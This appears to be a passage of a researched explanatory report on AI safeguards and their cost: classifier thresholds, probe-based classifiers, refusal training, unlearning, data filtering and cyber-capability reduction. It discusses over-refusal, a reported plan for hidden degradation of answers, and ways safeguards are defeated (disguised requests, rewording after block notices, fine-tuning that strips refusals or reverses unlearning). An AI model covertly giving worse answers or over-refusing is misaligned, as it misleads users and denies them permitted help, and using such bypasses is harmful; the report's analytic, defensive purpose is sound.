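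Strict settings look better than in this calculation once we account for repeated attacks and fallback models. An attacker can keep trying, so small differences in the miss rate add up. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, this falls to about 10%. (Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and a developer may ban them.) Fallback also makes each mistaken block less harmful, since the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be nothing on an easy question. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore reasonably accept a stricter threshold than one that can only refuse.

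### The safety margin for Fable 5

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security roughly by how dangerous they look, from clearly harmless, through ambiguous (such as finding vulnerabilities), to clearly harmful (such as building a chain of attacks). The classifier is meant to block ambiguous and harmful requests. The safety margin also blocks some harmless ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer, as Anthropic explained when it brought Fable 5 back.

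The margin gives some protection when someone disguises a request. Say a harmful request would normally score 8 and the threshold is 5. A disguise that takes 4 points off the score gets it through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 2, the same disguise fails, because 4 is still over the line. A disguise that works only on milder requests, ones that would have scored 3 without it, unlocks something that was probably harmless anyway. This is how Anthropic interpreted the bypass that Amazon found in June. (How well the margin resists determined attackers is a separate question, which depends on tests with real ones.)

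Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 mainly to save time. It wrote in the card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and that it would make the classifiers more precise afterwards. In August, it estimated that refining the biology classifier before the launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The wide margin clearly benefited people who wanted Fable 5 to edit legal contracts, since they got the model earlier and would hardly ever trigger the filter. Biologists, however, got Opus 4.8 instead on almost every question about their field.

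Anthropic's launch average, more than 95% of sessions without fallbacks, hides the same unevenness. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, was enthusiastic about the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Some of the blocking was deliberate, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 restrict dual-use security work. For people who do this work, the card recommends Opus 4.8, with approval through a verification programme. Under these rules, even a perfect classifier with no margin would block a professional who asked Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in her employer's software. Better training can reduce errors and allow a narrower margin, but this professional would still be blocked unless the developer changed the rules or found out who she was.

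The stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July is likely to flag the question from our programmer with the crashing photo site. His question has a lot in common with the requests that Amazon's researchers used to find flaws, and a classifier trained to recognise those requests will probably give it a higher score than before.

### Better classifiers

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while improving the classifier can reduce both. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 4.65. The curves overlap slightly, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Blocking requests that score above 2.33 catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 catches about 99.9%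 and wrongly blocks 5%. These are the two settings in the example above, and both use the same classifier.

Suppose better training moves the center of the harmful requests' curve up to 5.65. A threshold of 2.56 then catches 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only about 0.5% of harmless ones, or about 5,200 in a million requests. The improved classifier stops as many harmful requests as the strict setting did, while blocking about half as many harmless ones as the loose setting.

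Cunningham and colleagues tried to do this in practice. They first attacked a system of the 2025 type and found that it had trouble with messages that made sense only in context. For example, a model might call its chemicals "food flavorings" throughout an answer, and a classifier that checked only the answer could fail to recognize them. They replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the request. It was harder to get around but cost about 50% more to run.

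Cunningham and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes anything doubtful to a larger one. This also helps users, because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a closer check. In the final version, the first stage is a probe like the one that screens Fable 5's traffic. It adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

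Training a good probe took some care. The training examples carry one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two answers that start with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared paragraph, since half the answers that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token by how harmful the probe currently rated it. In their formula, the weight of token *t* is

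w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where z(t) is the probe's score at that token, the sum runs over all the scored tokens *s* in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The harmless opening gets a low score, so it has almost no weight and the probe can correctly rate it as safe. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one alarming word could not condemn a whole answer.

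The probe and the larger classifier also make different mistakes. On thousands of recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers. When one wrongly clears a request, the other has a fair chance of catching it, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues report for each design. A "serious jailbreak" here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

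| Design | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

From the first row to the last, refusals fall by about a third, serious jailbreaks per attempt by more than two thirds, and cost by over 95%. Much of the saving came from the probe passing only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Some of the other gains came from newer underlying models and more efficient software.

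The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's abstract implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the new rate look more than seven times lower. But when they rebuilt and tested the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The last step also raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%, and the drop in jailbreaks at that step rests on a single discovery. They also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did. There is good evidence that the trade-off can improve, but it doesn't show that every change helps everyone.

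In January, Anthropic had a system that refused 0.05% of requests. In June, it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that triggered in up to 5% of sessions. The two figures count different things, since one session can contain many requests, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Fable 5's rules were broader. The January system checked for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which are very rare. Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and a wide range of security work, which many people need for their jobs. They also covered *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rules this broad will stop a lot of honest people, however good the classifier is.

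### The limits that users could not see

Anthropic told users whenever it switched models for security and biology requests. For frontier AI development, meaning work on building the most powerful models, the first version of the system card said that Fable 5 would limit its help in ways "not visible to the user". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted this passage the day after the launch. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, without switching to a fallback model, but its answers would be worse than it could have given.

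The card named three methods that the system might use:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model. The system could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general.
- *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations while it works. They push the answer towards or away from some quality, such as technical detail.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the rest as they were. The system could switch this addition on for flagged requests only.

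All three change how the model works on a request, whereas a fallback hands the request to a different model. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of these methods made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that looked like distress, but said that the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. The limits covered tasks such as designing AI chips, building the systems that spread training across many computers, and preparing the first and largest stage of a model's training. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

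Researchers objected within hours. Willison was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Goldman (2026) collected other reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase the imbalance of power.

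Howard's and Ball's objections are about who gets to use the model for AI research, and would also apply to a visible restriction. Lambert and Willison also objected to the secrecy, which is a separate problem. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can take the question to another company's model, but one who gets a poor answer without a notice may spend days following bad advice or unknowingly publish an incorrect comparison of models. The low estimate of 0.03% doesn't resolve this, because nobody outside Anthropic could check it, and anyone working on AI who got a disappointing answer had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

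Anthropic gave a technical reason for the secrecy when it dropped the policy. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker learns from each notice that his wording scored above the threshold, and he can keep rewording until the notices stop. To withstand this, the developer needs a wide safety margin, which catches more harmless requests. A hidden limit gives the attacker much less information, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

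The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it means that openness leads to more false positives. But honest users need the notice for the same reason attackers want it, because it tells them whether the answer is the model's best. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June, two days after the launch, it had revised the system card. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its own argument. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of restriction entirely.

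The reversal changed one policy, but any developer can still use the methods. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode exposed a gap in AI companies' promises. Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, requires it either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic could train the model to follow this rule and then break the rule with software that intervenes while the model is running. A company could use the same technique to favour a government or to give worse answers to members of one political party, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Anthropic did disclose its hidden limits, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

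Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and to announce any others prominently. It also suggests they publish a "system spec" covering the whole product, including the filters and other software around the model. Employees could then blow the whistle if a company broke its word. Forethought admits that voluntary pledges offer fairly weak protection and hopes outside verification will eventually replace them.

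## Can a dangerous skill be removed from the model itself without harming the rest?

Classifiers, fallbacks and hidden limits all leave the dangerous skill in the model's weights, where someone could still get at it with a good enough jailbreak or by stealing the weights. If a developer could remove the skill, neither jailbreaks nor theft would matter much.

Removing a dangerous skill without harming others is difficult because training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, and the same weights help with many tasks. A change meant to stop a model from designing a nerve agent may also make it worse at organic chemistry homework. How much worse it gets, and how long the change lasts once somebody tries to reverse it, depend on the method.

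### Training a model to refuse

The most common method is to train the model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights until it refuses similar requests. The model still has the skill but withholds it, and any change to the weights can damage other abilities.

OpenAI saw this happen in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model further trained on people's ratings of answers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) called this loss an "alignment tax" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They recovered much of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. InstructGPT's training was meant to make the model more helpful as well as less harmful,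 so the loss can't be attributed to safety alone.

Later work tried to isolate the part due to safety, mostly in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports experiments on open reasoning models. Teaching a model to reason had weakened its earlier safety training, so the researchers retrained it on safety examples and measured the effect on its reasoning. They used two sets of examples. DirectRefusal answers harmful questions with a plain refusal, while SafeChain contains safe answers written by a larger reasoning model, including the working.

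Both sets made the models safer but worse at reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 percentage points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 points in another model, LIMO, or roughly one question in seven. The researchers expected SafeChain to do less damage to the DeepSeek model because a related model had written the SafeChain examples. But SafeChain also improved the DeepSeek model's safety less than the other models', so the trade-off between safety and reasoning remained.

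*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives an exact definition of the loss. Let θ₀ stand for the model's weights before safety training, θ for its weights afterwards, and J for its score on reasoning tasks. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

If Δ is negative, the safety tax is the size of the drop. For example, if a model solves 70 out of 100 problems before safety training and 62 afterwards, the tax is 8 points. If it solves 70 or more afterwards, the tax is zero.

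This definition leaves open whether there has to be a tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety examples will "inevitably" cause. The experiments better support a weaker claim, that this kind of training often reduces performance and that the amount depends a lot on how developers do it.

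Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this loss of performance. The survey describes Lin and colleagues' study of the alignment tax as the first comprehensive one. They got their best results from *model merging*, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches. One group of researchers wrote safety examples that prompt the model to use what it already knows about harm. Another froze the weights that matter most for reasoning, so safety training could change only the others. A third found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and performance.

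The method in *SAVeR$^2$* has three stages. It first uses examples to teach the model to consider safety in its reasoning. It then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, since a model learns little from questions it always or never gets right. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program scores them against checkable rules. Training on its own answers could plausibly do less damage than copying refusals someone else wrote, because the model stays closer to its usual way of answering. Still, the 2025 survey concluded that even the better methods it covered left a slight loss in performance.

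None of these results shows how much refusal training reduces performance in a product like Claude. The academic experiments add safety training at the end, to fairly small models, while a large developer can mix safety examples with everything else from the start. Anthropic's recent models became both more accurate and less prone to needless refusals. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 0.71% of harmless requests in the company's tests, while its successor refused 0.28%. This is encouraging, but the newer model also had better training in general, which could easily mask a performance loss of a few points from refusal training.

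Refusals are also easy to remove. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests by training it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. *Safety Tax* showed that ordinary reasoning training can undo earlier safety work unintentionally. A company that keeps the weights can control who trains its model and check the result. If it publishes them, refusal training stops only people who can't or don't bother to remove it.

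### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to damage knowledge that a model has already learned. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that comes close to being useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

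RMU works on the model's activations. The researchers collect a "forget" set of hazardous texts and a "retain" set of ordinary ones. They then adjust the weights in a few layers of the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = average over forget texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) denotes the changed model's activations on text x, and h₀(x) denotes the original model's. The vector u is a random direction chosen at the start, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text towards this direction, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. The second term, weighted by α, penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text.

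On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues got these scores:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Each question has four options, so someone who guessed would get 25%. The model lost most of what it knew about the hazardous topics, and its general knowledge score fell by one point. That score is an average, and it hides larger losses in some subjects close to the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues found that RMU largely spared general biology and computer science but also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A nursing student who asked the model how viruses spread would have got a worse answer as a result.

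The bigger problem is that the knowledge comes back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone RMU and trained them further on just ten examples unrelated to the removed topics. The models recovered most of their hazardous abilities. A model can't relearn virology from ten texts about something else, so it must still have had the knowledge. RMU had disrupted the internal activations that lead to the answer, and a little further training reversed the disruption.

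Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and then asked about the others. The facts were independent, so a model that had lost them all could not have worked out the others from the ones it was retrained on. With the unlearning methods they tried, retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in its initial training. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that 16 steps of further training could undo the best unlearning methods of the time.

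One way to make unlearning last is to throw away the old weights afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues made a model unlearn something and then trained a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model picked up the general abilities but not the hidden knowledge, because the first model's answers no longer showed any of it. A version that reused part of the old weights made the knowledge about as hard to restore as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. That could still be very expensive for a frontier model, and the experiments used much smaller ones.

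Unlearning may still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, since its customers can't retrain the model. But such a company already has classifiers, which it can adjust in a few weeks when they block too much. Unlearning would help most with published weights, but it has mostly failed there.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A more durable approach is to keep the model from ever learning the material. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts on dual-use biology. To save computation, they first used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then ran a small language model on those documents to determine which to drop. The filtering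 took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach the missing knowledge back, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned everything and then been given the safety treatments available at the time. A model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning, which takes far more training than recovering knowledge that was only hidden.

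Resistance to training doesn't help if someone gives the model the missing information. In the same experiments, the filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model retrieved it with a search tool. A filtered model may therefore be almost as useful as an unfiltered one to someone who has the right papers but too little expertise to understand them.

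It is also uncertain how well these results apply to frontier models. The largest open models have around three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in these experiments. A larger model learns more from each document, so it may learn more from the few that slip through a filter. It may also infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Checking this would be very expensive, because each comparison requires training a frontier model twice.

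Filtering is also hard for the developer to reverse. If vaccine researchers turn out to need something the filter removed, the developer has to train the model further or keep an unfiltered version for approved users and protect it from theft.

### Confining a skill to weights that can be deleted

*Knowledge localisation* aims to avoid some of these problems. The developer trains the model on all the data but steers the dangerous knowledge into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights.

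Training normally adjusts all the weights a little after each batch of text. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed a method called *gradient routing*, which blocks some of these adjustments. When the model reads a text about the dangerous topic, only the weights set aside for that topic may change. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. Shilov, Cloud, Gema and colleagues developed a variant in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) using small models. The skill to be removed was biology in models trained on English Wikipedia, and one of two languages in models trained on made-up stories.

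The study focused mainly on mistakes in the labels. If a data filter misses a document about pathogens, what the model learns from it spreads through the whole model. With localisation, a missed document can do less harm, because by then the model handles the topic mostly through the weights set aside for it, and much of what it learns from the unlabelled document ends up there too. When some labels were wrong, localisation removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of performance on other topics. Retraining the model to its former level took seven times as many steps as after RMU.

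A developer could in principle use one training run to make two models, one with the removable weights for vetted users and one without them for everybody else. It is unknown whether this works for full-size models. Biology in Wikipedia is also unusually easy to separate, since most articles are plainly about biology or plainly not. The method needs a topic that someone can label, but much of what makes a model good at breaking into computers doesn't fall under one.

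### Why computer security is harder than biology

In the earlier example, a programmer's photo site crashes when someone uploads a damaged image. To fix the crash, a model has to work out that the file's stated size is too small, so the code reserves too little memory and the extra data overwrites something next to it. An attacker needs the same explanation to take over the server, so a model that couldn't work it out would be useless for attacks but also a poor programmer. Biology seems different, because a model can help a pupil with photosynthesis or a doctor with blood pressure without having read how to make a particular virus spread more easily.

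Unlearning results can make the two fields look more alike than they are. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on cybersecurity questions almost to chance, but the questions were multiple choice and tested knowledge. An engineer who has forgotten the names of famous attacks can still find a vulnerability by reading a program's code.

The best recent evidence that hacking skill comes with general ability is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In its system card, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that its skill in this area probably comes from general improvement. The company compared it, with the guardrails off, with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5:

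| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete attacks on Chrome's code engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model found a usable flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs it took over completely | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

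The increase from 2 complete attacks to 99 is remarkable because it was unintended. If a company gets that much hacking skill as a by-product of better coding, it will struggle to remove the hacking skill without harming the coding.

But a model can still be trained on security material by accident. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, looked through its own data and found that cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in the text for one of the later stages of training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Anthropic's training data may well contain similar material, so some of Opus 5's skill could come from documents and exercises that a thorough filter would catch.

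The table also contains evidence that a model can be good at finding flaws without being as good at exploiting them. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many programs as Mythos 5 but took over far fewer of them. Building an attack takes specialised tricks that ordinary programmers rarely need, such as getting around the protections that modern browsers put between a bug and the rest of the computer. If a developer filtered out training texts about these tricks, the model might lose little of its everyday coding ability, and it could still help people like Maria, who needs somebody to find the flaw in her bakery's site.

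Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, fits this pattern. The Decoder reported that it was far behind leading US models at building attacks, and linked the gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's best answers. If he is right, that would explain the gap, because Fable 5's classifiers block most attack-building and its answers would contain little of it to copy. Lee and colleagues' second model similarly could not copy what the first no longer showed. But the accusation is unproven, and the measurement is rough. The US government's testing centre estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and NIST, the centre's parent agency, warned that this left more uncertainty than for other models.

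It is unclear how much safer a model would be if it were worse at building attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 5 try to break into simulated company networks with outdated software, reused passwords and no human defenders. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5. It completed one network in eight of ten attempts, and on a better-protected one it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model. Real intruders often get in through a stolen password or a server that nobody has updated. This takes persistence and a general understanding of computers more than original attacks, and a filter aimed at advanced attack-building would leave most of those abilities in place.

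So the usual claim that cyber skill can't be separated from coding skill is too strong. At least one specialised part of cyber skill seems removable, but a capable model without it could still do a lot of damage to a small business with weak security.

### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to reduce cyber abilities more than other skills in Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing. In the launch post, Anthropic said the model's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, the model it had just given to the Glasswing partners. It mentioned only in brackets that it had experimented with reducing these abilities "differentially", and it did not say how it had done this or how the reduction had affected other skills.

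The test results fit a modest success. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 solved 64.3% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real programming work, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Its score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, went from 74% to 73%, according to thezvi. Normally one would expect a model that is much better at programming to have improved at this too. (Small differences between the company's reports mean little, though. A summary of the Mythos Preview card by hugobowne, in *Section 3*, gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score on another security test, Cybench, where the figures published with Opus 4.7 give it 96%.)

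On the Firefox test, however, Opus 4.7 made at least partial progress in 45.2% of attempts, about twice the 22.8% for Opus 4.6. It built a complete attack in only 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. These results could mean that the model got better at the early steps while Anthropic held it back at the last one, but they could equally be a normal small improvement by a model in a lower class than Mythos. Finding out would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment. If Anthropic trained such a version, it did not publish the comparison in the launch post.

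However Anthropic reduced the skill in Opus 4.7, it didn't rely on that reduction. It released the model with classifiers for prohibited and high-risk security requests, and described it as a trial run for guardrails that would later protect stronger models. The reduction didn't hold back later models for long either. Three months later, Opus 5 built working attacks in 52.4% of its attempts on the Firefox test, and Anthropic put it behind almost the same classifiers as Fable 5.

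### Open models with reduced skills

Weakening a model was one of several safeguards for Anthropic. Companies that publish their weights have fewer choices, since they can't enforce filters or refusals on other people's copies. The Decoder quoted the UK's AI Security Institute as calling the misuse risk from increasingly skilled open models "persistent and irreversible". Attackers already use such models. In a Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

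An open-weight developer can still delay release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for tests and tighter controls, and Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Such a delay gives defenders a head start but doesn't change the model's skills after release. Alibaba went further and released its latest Qwen model without the weights, which protects against misuse by keeping the model closed. A company that wants to keep publishing the weights of strong models and also limit their use has to change those weights before release.

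Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, a week after China had proposed an export ban on some AI hacking tools. It removed the cyber material it found in the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks and kept the general coding skills. It also published a rare comparison with a similar version trained without these measures. On an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, that version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

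The effect is real but small. It doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but someone who can run the model several times on the same target will hardly notice if the failures are partly a matter of luck. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so the public got a better hacking tool than it had before, though a worse one than Moonshot could have released. If finding and exploiting flaws relied mainly on specialised texts, removing them should have hurt performance more. Either the filter missed a lot of them, or most of the skill comes from general coding. A single score for finding and exploiting together isn't enough to tell which.

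Moonshot also stated a modest aim, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, a model is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than what people can already get. That is a reasonable use of the idea of uplift, but the limit rises whenever any company releases a stronger model.

Tencent made a similar promise when it released its open model Hy4 in November. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points). It kept "defensive" content. This choice makes sense if the ability to build attacks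 can be separated from the rest of the skill. But it will hinder some honest users, since security teams use reverse engineering to study viruses and companies pay for penetration tests.

In its reported statements, Tencent describes what it removed but gives no before-and-after scores. It had published a comparison for an earlier preview of Hy4, in which 163 experts rated the preview's work on 203 engineering tasks at 2.99 out of 4 on average, slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The preview was therefore competitive, but measuring any performance lost to filtering would require comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

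The same is true of Moonshot's claim to have kept general coding skills. The company gave figures for the filter's effect on hacking, but the press reports contain none for its effect on ordinary programming. Nobody had independently verified the hacking scores when The Indian Express reported them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". That seems about right for the developer's costs, since filtering is cheap, but how much performance users lose is still a guess.

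The reported scores also describe K3.1 Pro as Moonshot trained it, but an attacker with the weights could train it further on descriptions of past attacks and the code that carries them out, which are easy to find online. K3.1 Pro already programs very well, whereas the model in *Deep Ignorance* knew little biology and had to be taught it, so further training might undo the filtering much faster. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Any well-equipped laboratory could then measure how much training it takes to bring K3.1 Pro from 81.0% back to 90.5%.

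## How is the performance cost of guardrails measured?

Moonshot could measure the effect of its filtering on performance because it had also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the filtering. A safety classifier like Fable 5's should be easier to assess, since the developer can compare the same model with the classifier on and off. But the public gets only the guarded version, so the people who tested Fable 5 in June 2026 had to decide how to handle the tasks it refused.

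### Three scores for one model

Researchers usually measure performance with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way to mark the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifier flags 20 of them. The strong model answers the other 80 and gets 72 right. A fallback model answers the 20 flagged tasks and gets 12 right.

Suppose the guardrails flag 20% of tasks, the strong model succeeds on 90% of the rest, and the fallback model succeeds on 60% of the flagged tasks. A tester can leave out the flagged tasks and report 90%, count every refusal as a failure and report 72%, or let the fallback answer and report 84%.

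Each score is accurate for a different kind of user. The 90% score applies to a lawyer whose work never triggers the filter, the 84% blended score to someone using the app, and the 72% score to a programmer whose software has no fallback.

To measure how much the guardrail lowers performance, we also need m, the strong model's success rate on the flagged tasks without the guardrail. If it would have got 15 of the 20 right, m is 75%.

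| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model on the tasks it answered | a | 90% |
| Refusals counted as failures | (1 − f)a | 72% |
| Blend with the fallback | (1 − f)a + fb | 84% |
| Strong model without guardrails | (1 − f)a + fm | 87% |

For a user who gets the fallback, the loss is the last row minus the one above it:

[(1 − f)a + fm] − [(1 − f)a + fb] = f(m − b).

In this example, the loss is 20% of 15 points, or 3 points. The strong model's results on ordinary tasks cancel out, so they do not affect the loss. Even a filter that constantly flags tasks does not reduce accuracy if the fallback does as well on those tasks as the strong model. Without a fallback, b is zero and the loss is fm, or 15 points.

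The true loss here is 3 points. Subtracting the blend from the first score gives 6, because the flagged tasks were harder than the rest and the strong model would have done worse on them too. If the flagged tasks had been easier than the rest, this method would have underestimated the loss.

Counting refusals as failures can change how two models compare. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can simulate an environment, counts them this way because a simulator that declines to respond is useless. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%, so their scores work out to about 7% and 22%. Both models scored just under 37% on the items each one answered.

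### Estimating the missing number

Anthropic can measure m by running Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Independent testers could not do this in June because Mythos 5 was available only to a few approved partners. Without m, they could not calculate the loss, even if they measured f, a and b exactly.

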